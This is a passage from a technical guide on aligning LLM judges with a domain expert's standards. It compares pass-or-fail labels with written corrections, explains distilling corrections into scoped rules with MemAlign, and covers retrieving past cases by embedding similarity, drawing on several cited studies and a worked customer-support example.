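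None of the three cites a study for its number. The best support for starting small is in the MemAlign post, where Databricks reports visible improvement after 2 to 10 examples. The Megagon study also supports starting small. In one of its tasks, a model predicted which of two video games a particular user would prefer, given critiques of up to 25 earlier predictions about that user. With about six critiques, three models achieved 69% to 84% of the improvement they achieved with all 25. All three did slightly worse with about twelve critiques than with six, so these figures are noisy.

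Ten corrections is thus a sensible start, but there is no evidence that ten is the minimum for alignment to work. The team can test the judge after the first batch and ask for more corrections if the same kinds of error persist.

The benefits claimed in the documentation are more doubtful than the numbers of examples it gives. According to Databricks, alignment improves agreement with humans by 30 to 50 percent, while according to MLflow, it reduces false positives and negatives by 30 to 50 percent. These are very different claims. If a judge starts at 70 percent agreement, halving its errors raises agreement to 85 percent, but increasing agreement by half would give an impossible 105 percent.

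### Why a sentence can teach more than a label

Databricks argues for written corrections because each one carries a lot of information. Information can be measured in *bits*, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail label carries at most one bit, and less when the answer is predictable. If 98% of replies pass, the average label carries only 0.14 bits.

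Suppose there are ten features that a reply might have, such as reassurance, a delivery date or the customer's name. The expert requires some of them and ignores the rest, and a reply passes if it has every required feature. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible rules. A sequence of $n$ labels can come out in at most $2^n$ ways, so to single out one rule the team needs

$$2^n \geq 1{,}024, \quad \text{that is,} \quad n \geq 10.$$

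Even ten labels are enough only if the team can show the expert ten replies that each lack a different single feature. Real replies can lack several features at once. If a failed reply lacks four, any of them could be the reason, and the label rules out only the 64 rules that require none of the four, which leaves 960. An expert could instead state the whole rule in one sentence: "It must reassure the customer and give a date, and nothing else matters."

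Most corrections are less complete than that. "Reassure the customer first" establishes that one feature is required, which leaves 512 rules instead of 960. A quick follow-up question is "Would you pass it if that were fixed?" If the expert says yes, the other three missing features aren't required, and only 64 rules remain.

This calculation understates the advantage of corrections because it assumes that the judge already has a list of ten features to consider. In practice, the judge has no such list, and many more features of a reply might matter. Suppose the expert requires just one feature, which could be any of 1,024. Identifying it from labels alone would again take at least ten examples, but it would take only one correction, such as "Reassure the customer first".

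A sentence can do this only because the judge can already recognize reassurance. For a correction like "Use the certified view", the judge also needs to be told which view the company has certified.

### When the expert's explanation is wrong

The argument assumes that the expert states the true rule, but experts often don't, sometimes because they can't find the words. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, asked 12 practitioners to correct an LLM's scores by describing the changes they wanted. One said, "I don't know how to phrase this", and others found that their instructions changed the scores unpredictably.

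Experts also leave out exceptions. "Reassure the customer first" is right for a late parcel but odd for someone asking about opening hours. Unlike a label, which applies to only one reply, a rule that is too broad can cause errors on replies the judge used to get right. The team can reduce this risk by asking the expert when the rule would not apply and checking it against replies the expert has already labelled.

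The hardest case is an expert who acts on a rule without being able to state it. In the EvalGen study, participants were checking an LLM that extracted well-known names from tweets, and all of them wanted no hashtags in the output. One wanted any name that appeared as a hashtag, such as "#Nike", left out, while another accepted "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen produced the same check for both, which looked only for the symbol and so matched only the second participant's grades. The first could explain what they meant only after grading several outputs.

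It's unclear how common this is. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers how much they valued eight qualities in a research idea, such as originality and clarity, and then had them rate ideas on each quality and overall. A score that combined each researcher's quality ratings, weighted by how much they said they valued each quality, strongly predicted their overall rating. This is weaker evidence that researchers know their own standards than it seems, because someone who rates an idea highly on most of the qualities will usually rate it highly overall, whatever weights they state.

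A wrong correction can seriously mislead a judge because models tend to treat what is in their prompts as true. Hassell and colleagues gave GPT-5 critiques that argued for the wrong answer. Its accuracy on a task of sorting items under several conditions fell from 81.6% without critiques to 26% with them. This is an extreme test because each critique was about the question the model was answering. A wrong correction of a past reply should mislead a judge less.

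The record should keep both the label and the written correction. If the support lead's labels conflict with the reason given in a correction, the team should ask the lead about those replies before relying on the correction.

### Experiments comparing labels and corrections

Databricks ran the most direct comparison of labels and written feedback, aligning a judge with labels only, feedback only and both. It used a single dataset about whether a model correctly interprets technical jargon. Feedback had a slight advantage over labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed as examples were added. Databricks concludes that experts who have time for only a few examples should explain their reasoning, and that otherwise labels alone may be enough. The experiment tested only one small judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, and the benchmark that supplied the dataset used GPT-4, not human experts,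 to write its feedback.

The Megagon study is much larger, with six models and seven datasets. Three datasets test facts or logic, and the other four ask which of two games, books, anime titles or films a particular user would prefer. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a training question.
2. The same model receives the correct answer and writes a critique of its own attempt.
3. For each test question, the system finds the five most similar training questions.
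4. The model answers the test question with those five examples in its prompt, either with the correct answers alone or with the critiques, which also restate the correct answers.

Critiques beat plain answers in 32 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset, by 4.1 percentage points on average. Adding a summary of all the critiques raised the advantage to 4.6 points, which was 8.1 points above the same models with no examples. The summary alone did no better than the labelled examples. The study's 95% interval for the 4.1-point gain is 2.3 to 6.0 points, which is probably too narrow because it treats the 42 results as independent although they come from the same seven datasets.

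A model wrote every critique from the correct answer and its existing knowledge, so the critiques contained no new information about the task or the user. The results therefore don't test the information argument. The critiques helped by spelling out what each example implied, much of which stronger models can work out for themselves. On the four preference tasks, which most resemble learning one expert's standards, critiques beat plain answers by an average of 8.5 points for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.3 for GPT-5. A support lead's correction can add information that no model could work out from the label, but the study doesn't measure how much that information helps.

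Critiques also helped least on PubMed, a set of technical medical questions, because the facts needed for one question were rarely useful for another. The correction about Friday deliveries to one island has the same limitation.

Chopra and colleagues tested scoring rules written by people. They used a *prompt optimiser*, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt to improve its score on labelled examples. They gave it either one labelled example for each point on the scale or the written scoring guidelines that came with each dataset, then measured how often the resulting scores exactly matched the experts' labels.

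| Task | Original prompt | Labelled examples | Written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of injuries, 1–4 | 36% | 46% | 78% |
| Persuasiveness of essays, 1–6 | 12% | 31% | 41% |
| Relevance of products, 0–2 | 54% | 54% | 56% |

Written rules did better in every comparison, though by only two points on product relevance. The rules were complete guidelines, which contain far more than a few corrections written between other tasks, so these results are close to the best case for written guidance.

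A smaller comparison in the EvalGen study suggests that a little human guidance can help more than many labels. An older tool used labels for all 100 of an LLM's product descriptions and chose its own criteria. EvalGen used only 16 labels, but the researchers gave it the four criteria that mattered. EvalGen's checks caught 73% of the bad descriptions, compared with 49% for the older tool, and both tools wrongly failed 39% of the good ones. On a second dataset, of medical notes, the two tools performed equally.

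These results favor asking for corrections when the expert will grade only a few replies, especially if a model couldn't guess the expert's standard. They don't show how much a real expert's corrections add to that expert's labels, because none of these experiments compared the two.

### How grading changes the expert's criteria

Shankar and colleagues also found that people need criteria to grade outputs, but that grading changes their criteria. They call this *criteria drift*. Nine practitioners used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. Five wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of error, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most entries to be proper nouns. One of them also failed outputs they thought were fine, to stay consistent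 with their earlier grades.

The same could easily happen at the shop. The support lead might fail the first few replies for not reassuring the customer, then decide at the fifteenth that a simple question needs no reassurance. The judge would then receive early corrections that contradict the later ones.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that people's criteria never fully settle, because they depend on the outputs people see. Their study was too short to establish this. They also supplied the task, so some participants may have been forming a standard for the first time. A support lead who has handled complaints for years probably starts with firmer views.

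Later work partly supports this distinction. The 12 practitioners in the study by Chopra and colleagues also discovered their criteria as they read outputs. The researchers then built Attune, a tool that proposes criteria from the data and lets users edit them, and tried it with eight domain experts in fields including healthcare and law. Most added or deleted a few criteria at the start but rarely returned to them afterwards. These sessions were also short, and the ready-made list may have discouraged the experts from looking for other criteria.

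Zhang and colleagues looked at a longer period, with 63 researchers rating the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The two ratings agreed only moderately, with an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the weight the researchers gave to each quality didn't change significantly, and the average rating rose by only 0.44 points out of 10, which could be chance. Despite the paper's title, this looks more like inconsistency than a steady change in standards. A changed label is therefore not enough to show that the expert's rule has changed, and the team should ask for the reason before rewriting anything.

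A few habits make drift easier to handle. One EvalGen participant thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing criteria. The support lead could likewise read a batch before writing any corrections, then reread the first few corrections at the end of the batch and change any that no longer seem right. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some items in every round, which helps show whether the expert has become stricter or more lenient.

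Newer tools support some of this revision. *EvalAssist* (2025) lets users test and refine a judge's criteria as they go. MultEval lets several experts propose changes to shared criteria, attach examples and see the history of each proposal. Two of the people Chiang and colleagues interviewed wanted time to think alone before a group discussion, so it makes sense for experts to write their corrections before seeing anyone else's.

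## Turning corrections into general rules

Each of the support lead's corrections is about one reply, but the judge has to grade thousands of others. *Distillation* turns a batch of corrections into general rules, which the judge receives along with its rubric. Databricks calls the stored rules *semantic memory*, after psychologists' term for general knowledge as opposed to memories of particular events.

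MemAlign uses a second language model, the *reflection model*, to extract the rules. It then appends them to the judge's instructions as a list of "Distilled Guidelines", according to MLflow's guide to the method, *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*.

### From a batch of records to a list of rules

Suppose the shop distils five feedback records:

| Record | Subject | Label | Written correction |
|---|---|---|---|
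| 1 | Late birthday parcel | Fail | "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after." |
| 2 | Late parcel | Fail | "Reassure before explaining the delay. 'Thank you for your patience' doesn't count." |
| 3 | Missing parcel | Fail | "It tells the customer to ring the courier. We ring the courier for them." |
| 4 | Late parcel | Pass | "Short, but it reassures first, and the customer only wanted a date." |
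| 5 | Island delivery | Fail | "It promises Friday, but this courier doesn't serve the island on Fridays." |

Distillation then takes four steps.

1. *Read the batch.* The reflection model receives the rubric, any existing rules and the full records. It needs the customer's message and the chatbot's reply as well as the correction, because "Reassure the customer first" contains no information about which customers need reassurance.
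2. *Propose rules.* For each correction, the model writes a rule that would have led the judge to the expert's verdict. One correction may produce two rules, or none if it concerns a single case.
3. *Compare and merge.* The model checks the proposals against each other, the existing rules and the rubric. Records 1 and 2 produce nearly the same rule, so it keeps one version and adds the detail about "Thank you for your patience".
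4. *Link each rule to its sources.* The model stores the numbers of the records that support the rule.

The result might be:

| Rule | Source records |
|---|---|
| If a parcel is late, the reply must reassure the customer before explaining why. A polite phrase such as "Thank you for your patience" is not reassurance. | 1, 2, 4 |
| If someone needs to contact the courier, the reply must offer to do it for the customer. | 3 |
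| This courier does not deliver to the island on Fridays. | 5 |

Merging rules is risky because two rules can share most of their words but mean different things. For example, a program that groups rules by similarity could easily put "Reassure a customer who asks about a late parcel" together with "Don't reassure a customer who asks about opening hours". If the model then keeps only one, the judge loses either the rule or its exception. It is safer to use similarity only to find possible duplicates, then have the model compare their source records before it merges anything.

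The links let the support lead check a rule against the replies it came from and remove the rule if its source turns out to be wrong. MemAlign's `unalign` operation removes the knowledge derived from the records a user selects, so MemAlign must keep some link between rules and records.

The guide does not include the reflection model's prompt, explain how MemAlign handles duplicate rules, or specify what happens to a rule with three source records when a user removes one of them. By default, MLflow runs up to eight distillation calls in parallel. Calls running at the same time don't have access to each other's new rules, so they may produce duplicates. MemAlign is open source, so a team that depends on these details can find them in the code. The installed version is the one to check, because MLflow labels the method experimental and warns that its interface may change.

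### Which future replies a correction should affect

The hardest part of distillation is deciding how far a correction extends. A rule has a condition, which determines the replies it applies to, and a requirement, which those replies must meet. "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after" gives the requirement clearly but contains no condition. At least three rules are consistent with it:

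- *Too narrow:* "If a birthday parcel is late, the reply must reassure the customer before explaining the delay."
- *Too broad:* "Every reply must reassure the customer before anything else."
- *Well scoped:* "If the customer reports a problem that is likely to worry or frustrate them, the reply must reassure them before explaining it. Routine questions need no reassurance."

Now a customer asks how to reset a password. The chatbot replies, "Choose 'Forgot password' on the sign-in page, and we'll email you a link." The support lead would pass this reply, but under the broad rule, the judge fails it for lacking reassurance. The judge doesn't fail it under the narrow rule or the well-scoped rule, so we can't use this reply to tell which of those two is better.

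A second password reset case distinguishes between them. This customer has been locked out all morning, has tried three times, and needs to change an order before it ships. The chatbot replies, "Your account locked after repeated failed attempts. Use the link below to reset your password." The support lead would fail this reply for the same reason as the one about the birthday parcel.

| Rule | Routine reset (expert passes) | Locked-out customer (expert fails) |
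|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | Pass | Pass (wrong) |
| Too broad | Fail (wrong) | Fail |
| Well scoped | Pass | Fail |

The message has the same subject in both cases, so a condition based on subject, such as "password resets", would not work either. The support lead cares about the customer's situation.

A rule that is too broad can do much more harm than one that is too narrow. Suppose that 150 of every 1,000 replies go to customers with a worrying problem, and that 60 of these replies lack reassurance, including 4 about late birthday parcels. Of the 850 routine replies, 765 contain no reassurance and need none. If nothing else is wrong with the replies, a judge with no rule about reassurance agrees with the support lead on 94% of the 1,000. The narrow rule fixes 4 errors, which raises agreement to 94.4%. The broad rule fixes all 60 but adds 765 new ones, which lowers agreement to 23.5%.

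The narrow rule leaves most of the correction unused, but the broad one makes the judge far worse. When the team cannot ask the expert, it should choose the narrower scope and widen it if later corrections support that. But the list may then fill up with separate rules for birthday parcels, lost refunds and locked accounts when one rule would cover all three.

Asking the expert is better, and it takes very little time when the possible scopes fit inside one another. Suppose the rule might cover late birthday parcels, all late parcels, all worrying problems or every message. The team can choose among these four scopes with two questions. It first asks whether the rule applies to the locked-out customer. If it does, the team asks about the routine reset to decide between worrying problems and every message. If it doesn't, the team asks about a late parcel that isn't a birthday present to decide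 between the two parcel scopes.

Sometimes an existing label settles the question. If the support lead has already passed a routine answer that contains no reassurance, the broad rule must be wrong. This is another reason to include passing answers in the batch.

A MemAlign judge receives every rule for every item, so any condition on when a rule applies has to be in the rule's wording. Neither of the sample rules in the MemAlign post has an explicit condition. "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language" doesn't need one, because a safety judge should always consider intent. "Always prefer certified views over raw tables" is right for revenue, but some of the company's data may have no certified view, and the judge then has to infer that the rule doesn't apply.

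Consistent wording also helps. In a rule that begins "It must be polite", "it" could mean the customer's message or the chatbot's. For a separate judge that checks every item against the same guidelines, Databricks tells users to call the application's input "the request" and its output "the response".

### Scoping in the Knowledge Assistant study

Another way to control scope is to keep all the feedback but show the model only the part relevant to each item. Databricks' *Agent Learning from Human Feedback (ALHF)* describes doing this with Knowledge Assistant, a product that answers questions about a customer's documents. In one example, the assistant answered a database question with the function `weekofyear()`, which works in several versions of SQL but not in PostgreSQL, the version the users preferred. An expert wrote that answers should be compatible with PostgreSQL. That comment should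 affect answers to later questions about SQL but not to one about which charting library to use.

Knowledge Assistant stores every comment and retrieves the relevant ones for each new question. It also has to select which of its components a comment should change. For example, one comment changes both the document search and the written answer when a user later asks how to find the difference between two dates. A judge that grades with a single prompt doesn't have to make this selection.

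The researchers tested the assistant on questions about Databricks' own documentation. They defined what an expert would expect of the answers, wrote short comments on some of the assistant's answers based on those expectations, and then gave it questions it hadn't seen. With up to 32 comments, the share of answers that met the expectations, which Databricks calls *feedback adherence*, rose from 11.7% to nearly 80%. The assistant's score for matching the reference answers rose by 12 percentage points.

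This study used feedback to adapt an agent that writes answers, not the two LLM judges that graded them. The result is good evidence that a few comments can improve a model's work on questions nobody commented on. It doesn't establish that the same comments would make a judge agree with the expert, because a judge has to recognise faults in answers it did not write, including answers that only partly meet the standard.

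The size of the gain also depends on how varied the expectations were, and Databricks doesn't report how many there were. If there were only a few, 32 comments could have covered each one several times. The feedback adherence score would fall if the assistant failed to apply a comment, but not necessarily if it applied one to the wrong question. The better match with the reference answers suggests that misapplied comments did little damage overall, though both measures rely on LLM judges, and Databricks reports no comparison of those judges with people.

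### Inferring rules from edits and preferences

Some experts would rather fix a reply than explain what is wrong with it. In 2024, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues proposed learning from these fixes in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. Their framework, PRELUDE, treats each edit a user makes to a model's draft as evidence of an unstated preference. Their method, CIPHER, uses a language model to describe the preference that would explain the edit. For a new text, CIPHER finds the most similar past situations, combines the preferences inferred from them and adds the result to the prompt. Like Knowledge Assistant, it uses similarity to decide where a preference applies. The researchers tested it on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user.

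Google's open-source Model Alignment library includes a related workflow. A language model derives guidelines from critiques of an output or direct edits to it, then uses those guidelines to update a prompt.

An edit shows exactly what the expert wanted in one case, but often not why. If the support lead deletes "The depot had to relabel the parcel", they may have found the sentence too technical, too long or in the wrong place. Each explanation leads to a different rule, and a written correction would show which is right.

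A choice between two replies contains even less information, but you can infer rules from a set of choices. *Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) starts from about 20 pairs of responses, each with one marked as preferred. A language model proposes principles that would explain the preferences. A program groups similar principles, removes duplicates and tests the rest on other pairs, then ranks them by how widely they apply and how accurately they predict the preferred response. Finally, a model combines the best ones into a *specification* of 150 to 300 words, which goes into the prompt of the model that writes the responses.

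The researchers compared these specifications with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune a model on preference pairs (here, up to 1,000). Averaged over seven datasets, an LLM judge preferred the response written with the specification to the DPO model's response 75% of the time. But the specification beat the unadapted model in 70% of comparisons and DPO beat it in 71%, so it's safer to conclude that the two methods helped about equally. The judge's accuracy was also limited, as it picked the response already marked as better only 60% to 70% of the time in checks on three of the datasets.

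Most of the study, like Databricks' work on Knowledge Assistant, is about a model that writes responses. But in one experiment, Krishnan and colleagues tested the principles in a judge. The judge counted how many principles each response in a pair satisfied and chose the response with the higher count. The researchers compared its accuracy with that of the same judge without the principles.

| Dataset | Judge alone | Judge with principles |
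|---|---|---|
| Code with planted bugs | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Secure and vulnerable code | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Therapy responses | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Technical questions and answers | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Admitting the limits of one's knowledge | 77.3% | 72.7% |

Average accuracy rose from 77.3% to 80.6%, but the whole gain came from the code-security dataset. On the other four, the average fell slightly, from 85.3% to 84.1%. The last dataset had only 44 test pairs, so its drop amounts to two pairs. The principles helped most where the judge alone did no better than chance, which fits the idea that rules are most useful when they contain information the judge lacks. The counting method may also have limited the judge's accuracy, since it gives a trivial principle as much weight as a vital one.

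The specifications did worst on a dataset of general requests to an assistant, where they beat the unadapted model in only 55% of comparisons, while DPO beat it in 70%. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of requests, which no short list of principles could cover, and suggest writing separate specifications for different tasks. Separate specifications could also help a shop whose judge grades replies about deliveries, refunds and products, if the support lead applies different standards to each.

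The results were also unstable. On the smallest dataset, a specification based on 20 pairs won 93% of comparisons with DPO, one based on 30 won 27%, and one based on 40 won 75%. Adding pairs can apparently make the rules much worse, so a team should keep the old list until it has tested the new one.

The format of the principles also affected the results. With randomly chosen pairs, principles written as a descriptive paragraph won 70% of comparisons with DPO on average over five datasets, while the same principles in a numbered list won 47%. The paragraph did better under four of the five ways of choosing pairs. MemAlign gives its judge a list. A judge may not respond to format in the same way as a model writing answers, but this would be easy to test.

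### How rules fail

*Rules can contradict each other.* Suppose the list contains both "Reassure the customer first" and "Give the delivery date first". A reply can't do both, and the judge's verdict may depend on which rule it follows. Often the rules conflict because they are missing a condition. If the source records show that the first correction involved a customer upset about a late parcel, and the second a customer who only wanted to know when an order would arrive, adding those conditions resolves the conflict. If the situations were alike, the support lead has to choose, because the reflection model has no basis for deciding which correction to ignore.

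Contradictions between rules get harder to find as the list grows. Twenty rules make 190 pairs to compare, and 50 make 1,225. A program can have a model check every pair, but an expert reading the list will probably miss some contradictions.

*The list can become too long.* If each of 50 corrections adds a 25-word rule, the judge receives 1,250 extra words with every reply, at least four times the length of a specification in the study by Krishnan and colleagues. The team pays to process those words, and the judge may fail to apply the one rule that matters. A list of distilled rules that nobody prunes can also run into length limits and accumulate contradictions, the same problems Databricks criticises in hand-written prompts. It helps to merge rules that share a requirement and to move rarely needed facts, such as the courier's schedule for one island, to a reference table or the stored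 cases.

*A rule can restate the rubric.* Vague corrections tend to cause this. The reflection model might turn "Too cold" into "Replies should have a warm and empathetic tone", which adds nothing if the rubric already requires empathy. Repetition may also lead the judge to give that criterion too much weight. A simple check is whether someone who had read only the rubric could have written the rule. They could not have written "'Thank you for your patience' is not reassurance", because it settles how to read the criterion.

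A team should hope to get rules of this more specific kind. In *Using MemAlign to Improve Evaluation of Traditional Machine Learning in Genie Code*, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues report that the distilled rules for one of their judges filled gaps in its rubric with reference points, examples and counterexamples. However, rules without stored cases made two of their already accurate judges worse.

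General rules can also bring in standards from outside the judge's task. MLflow illustrates distillation with a politeness judge, and one rule in the sample output begins "Responses must be factually accurate". A judge that followed it would fail a courteous reply for giving the wrong date. This mistake is easy to make when an expert's comment on a reply covers several faults at once.

Reading the rules won't catch all of this. Krishnan and colleagues warn that people may treat readable rules as guarantees even when the model doesn't reliably follow them. The team should run the judge with and without each new rule on replies the expert has already labelled, leaving the held-out set untouched. If the judge still passes the source replies that the expert failed, the rule isn't working and probably needs clearer wording. If it now fails replies that the expert passed, the rule is probably too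 broad. MLflow's guide doesn't describe this test as part of MemAlign, so the team has to run it separately.

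## Storing past cases and retrieving the relevant ones

Some corrections don't make good rules. The support lead might fail a reply about a parcel left with a neighbour for reasons that depend on the customer's tone, the neighbour and the value of the order. A rule covering all of this would be long and rarely apply again. The alternative is to keep the whole feedback record and show it to the judge when a similar reply comes up.

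These records make up the judge's *episodic memory*, which is separate from its semantic memory of rules. In MemAlign, episodic memory holds mainly edge cases that the judge got wrong, which MLflow describes as anchors for situations that are hard to generalise.

### How retrieval finds a similar case

To pick the relevant records, a program usually compares their *embeddings*. An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If $q$ is the embedding of the new item and $r$ is the embedding of a record, their *cosine similarity* is

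$$\cos(q, r) = \frac{\sum_i q_i r_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i r_i^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows from the same point. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Top-k retrieval* computes the similarity of the new item to every record and puts the $k$ most similar in the judge's prompt. By default, MLflow sets $k$ to 5 for MemAlign and uses OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small as the embedding model.

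The individual numbers in a real embedding have no simple meaning. But suppose the shop's embeddings have only three numbers, for how much a text concerns accounts, deliveries and a customer in distress. The judge has to grade the reply to the customer who was locked out all morning, which explains the lock without reassuring them. Its embedding is (4, 0, 3), and the store holds three records:

| Record | Expert's label | Embedding | Similarity to the new item |
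|---|---|---|---|
| Routine password reset | Pass: "Quick and clear. Nothing to reassure them about." | (5, 0, 0) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
| Late birthday parcel | Fail: "Reassure the customer first. The explanation comes after." | (0, 4, 3) | 9/25 = 0.36 |
| Island delivery | Fail: "This courier doesn't serve the island on Fridays." | (0, 5, 0) | 0/25 = 0 |

The nearest record is on the same topic as the new reply but doesn't have the same fault. With $k = 1$, the judge receives only a password reply that contained no reassurance and that the support lead passed, so it may pass the new reply too. The correction it needs is in the record about the parcel. With $k = 2$, it receives both records, but it still has to work out that the customer's distress matters more than the topic.

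### What to embed

Which past cases the search retrieves depends on which part of each record the team embeds. Embedding only the customer's message finds customers in similar situations, but not replies with similar faults. Embedding the message and the reply together, as ffai's *Memory Vector Recall* does for past conversations, takes the reply into account, though a long reply can then outweigh a short message. The written correction describes the fault best, but a new reply has no correction to compare with the stored ones.

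One way around this is to have a model describe each item in one line, such as "anxious customer, reply opens with an explanation", and embed the description. This adds a model call for every reply. It also relies on the model detecting the fault, which is what the judge has trouble doing. MLflow's guide doesn't specify which fields MemAlign embeds.

A small store may not need embeddings. In *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), a model lists the files in its memory, picks the relevant ones by name and reads them before it starts a task. This is less sophisticated than embedding search, but simple and easy to inspect. A shop with 16 records could give each one a descriptive title and let a model choose. A title like "Upset customer, no reassurance" would give the model a fair chance of linking that record to the locked-out customer.

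### Storing the judge's own errors

Hasanbeig, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *ALLURE*, tried an early version of this idea at Microsoft. GPT-4 marked the answers of eight language models to planning problems, such as finding a route through connected rooms. Each problem had a known answer, so a program could check GPT-4's marks for errors and turn each error into an example with the correct mark. A person checked each example before it was stored. When GPT-4 marked another answer, its prompt included the stored examples about the same map.

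GPT-4 sometimes generalised from these examples. It first rejected the answer "1, Left, 2" because the expected answer was "1, 2", although "Left" only named the path between the two rooms. After receiving an example in which "3, Left, 6" was correct, it accepted "1, Left, 2".

More examples did not always help. Over 504 answers, GPT-4's marking got worse as the researchers added up to 30 examples, then improved overall at 45. They drew the examples at random, so the dip may be due more to which examples they drew than to how many. A second test supports this explanation, as GPT-4 made 19 errors with the full set of examples and 62 without the examples of answers that had fooled it by repeating keywords from the question. Without the examples of long, rambling answers, it made only 23.

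ALLURE is weak evidence that storing an expert's cases helps. Its planning problems each had one right answer, and the paper does not say whether the test excluded the answers used to make the examples, so leakage may have inflated the final score. Its most useful lesson is that the stored cases need to include an example of each important kind of error.

### Precedents compared with written rules

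Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, compared past decisions with written rules directly. Their method borrows from courts that follow precedent:

1. An embedding model finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. GPT-4 Turbo considers each case separately and decides whether it is relevant.
3. The most common decision among the relevant cases becomes the verdict. If there is a tie, the closest case decides.

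In the comparison method, the same model received written guidelines and gave its own verdict. Chen and Zhang tested both methods on comments that moderators of three Reddit communities had kept or removed, and on social media posts that two groups of people had rated for toxicity from 1 to 5. People recruited from similar groups also tried both methods.

| Whose decisions the method had to match | Gain from cases over rules, LLM | Gain from cases over rules, people |
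|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic posts but not been targets | 23.6 points | 16.7 points |
| Raters who had been targets | 20.8 points | 19.1 points |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.9 points | 23.3 points |
| r/Games | 32.9 points | 16.0 points |
| r/AmItheAsshole | Not significant | Not significant |

These gains are large, but they were measured against weak rules. The rules were public community guidelines and general instructions for rating toxicity, whereas past decisions also reflect the moderators' unwritten norms. Rules distilled from the same decisions might have done much better, but Chen and Zhang did not test any. The human results also rest on few cases, with only ten comments for r/Coronavirus.

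The third step was important. The human participants also gave their own verdicts after reading the past cases, which they did not have to follow. In the four groups where cases had beaten rules, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on the guidelines. The pattern reversed in r/AmItheAsshole, where the free verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those based on the guidelines.

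MemAlign takes the freer approach of showing the judge past cases and letting it reach its own verdict. Chen and Zhang did not test this approach with an LLM because the cases would not all fit in the model's prompt. Letting the cases decide would be risky for the shop. In the password example, any tie would be decided by the nearest record's label, which is wrong for the new reply.

### Retrieving criteria instead of verdicts

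Retrieval can also help write the rubric. In *RubricRAG*, Dhole and Agichtein (2026) had the language model Qwen3-14B write a separate rubric for each question put to a health assistant. The prompt included rubrics that physicians had written for the 20 most similar questions. An LLM judge then scored answers with the generated rubric and with the physicians' rubric for the same question.

The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.43 when the model wrote rubrics without examples, 0.47 with randomly chosen examples and 0.50 with similar ones. Turning off the model's reasoning raised the correlation with similar examples to 0.55, but there is no matching result for random examples, so a fair estimate of the gain from similarity is small, about 0.03.

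Retrieved rubrics made the generated ones more complete. By one measure, the share of the physicians' criteria that the model missed fell from 56% to 41%. But the generated criteria also overlapped more. For instance, a rubric might reward an answer for advising an urgent transfer to hospital and also penalise it for failing to, which counts the same point twice. The shop could use this method for unusual requests that its rubric doesn't cover, but the support lead would need to check the new criteria.

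### How many cases to retrieve

*PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence about a single person's standards. In the study, 32 trained annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies for helpfulness or harmlessness, with "neutral" as a third option. Four LLMs then predicted each annotator's choices from one, two, four or eight of that person's earlier judgments.

| Past judgments in the prompt | Accuracy on harmlessness | Accuracy on helpfulness |
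|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.4% | 49.1% |
| 2 | 47.2% | 51.1% |
| 4 | 50.0% | 51.9% |
| 8 | 50.3% | 51.9% |

The gains had almost stopped by four examples. An annotator's own judgments worked better as examples than other people's, by 2.8 points on harmlessness and 4.4 on helpfulness, so the models learned a little about the individual. But averaged over all the settings tested, the models did not significantly beat a program that always guessed the annotator's most common choice.

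This study also compares labels with real people's explanations, which the earlier experiments on written corrections did not do. After judging, the annotators watched a replay and explained their decisions aloud. Adding these explanations to the labels raised accuracy from 48.9% to 50.5% on harmlessness and from 50.1% to 53.7% on helpfulness. The explanations were transcribed speech, and the annotators were not correcting a judge, so a focused correction from an expert may help more.

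He and colleagues chose past judgments at random, so their results are only a rough guide to $k$. Chen and Zhang retrieved similar cases and found no single best number. Accuracy levelled off at three to five cases in some groups but was still rising at ten for r/Games, and very small values of $k$ gave erratic results. MemAlign's default of five is a sensible starting point, although five is nearly a third of the records for a shop that has 16.

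The mix of labels matters as well. If the five nearest records are all late-parcel replies that the support lead failed, the judge may learn to fail all replies about late parcels. He et al. balanced the labels among their examples where they could. The shop could do the same by retrieving the nearest passes and the nearest failures separately.

### When nothing in the store is similar

Top-$k$ retrieval always returns $k$ records, however poorly they match. If a customer asks whether the shop can engrave a ring and no record mentions engraving, the judge still receives five cases about parcels and passwords.

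A minimum similarity prevents this, but it is hard to set. The sample code in ffai's documentation uses 0.3. In the password example, that would keep the useful parcel record and drop the one about the island. A minimum of 0.5 would drop the parcel record too and leave only the misleading one. Typical similarities also differ between embedding models, so the team has to choose the minimum by looking at its own records. MLflow's guide doesn't mention a minimum for MemAlign.

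Another option is to have a model check each retrieved case for relevance, as Chen and Zhang did. But if the model rejects every case, their method applies its tie-breaking rule, so the closest case determines the verdict even though the model rejected it. It would be better for the shop's judge to fall back on the rubric and the distilled rules, and for the team to add the reply to the support lead's next batch, because the store has no relevant case for it.

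A larger store fills some of these gaps, but Databricks warns that retrieval gets harder as the store grows and that a model can learn the wrong lessons from poor records.

### What a past case does to a decision

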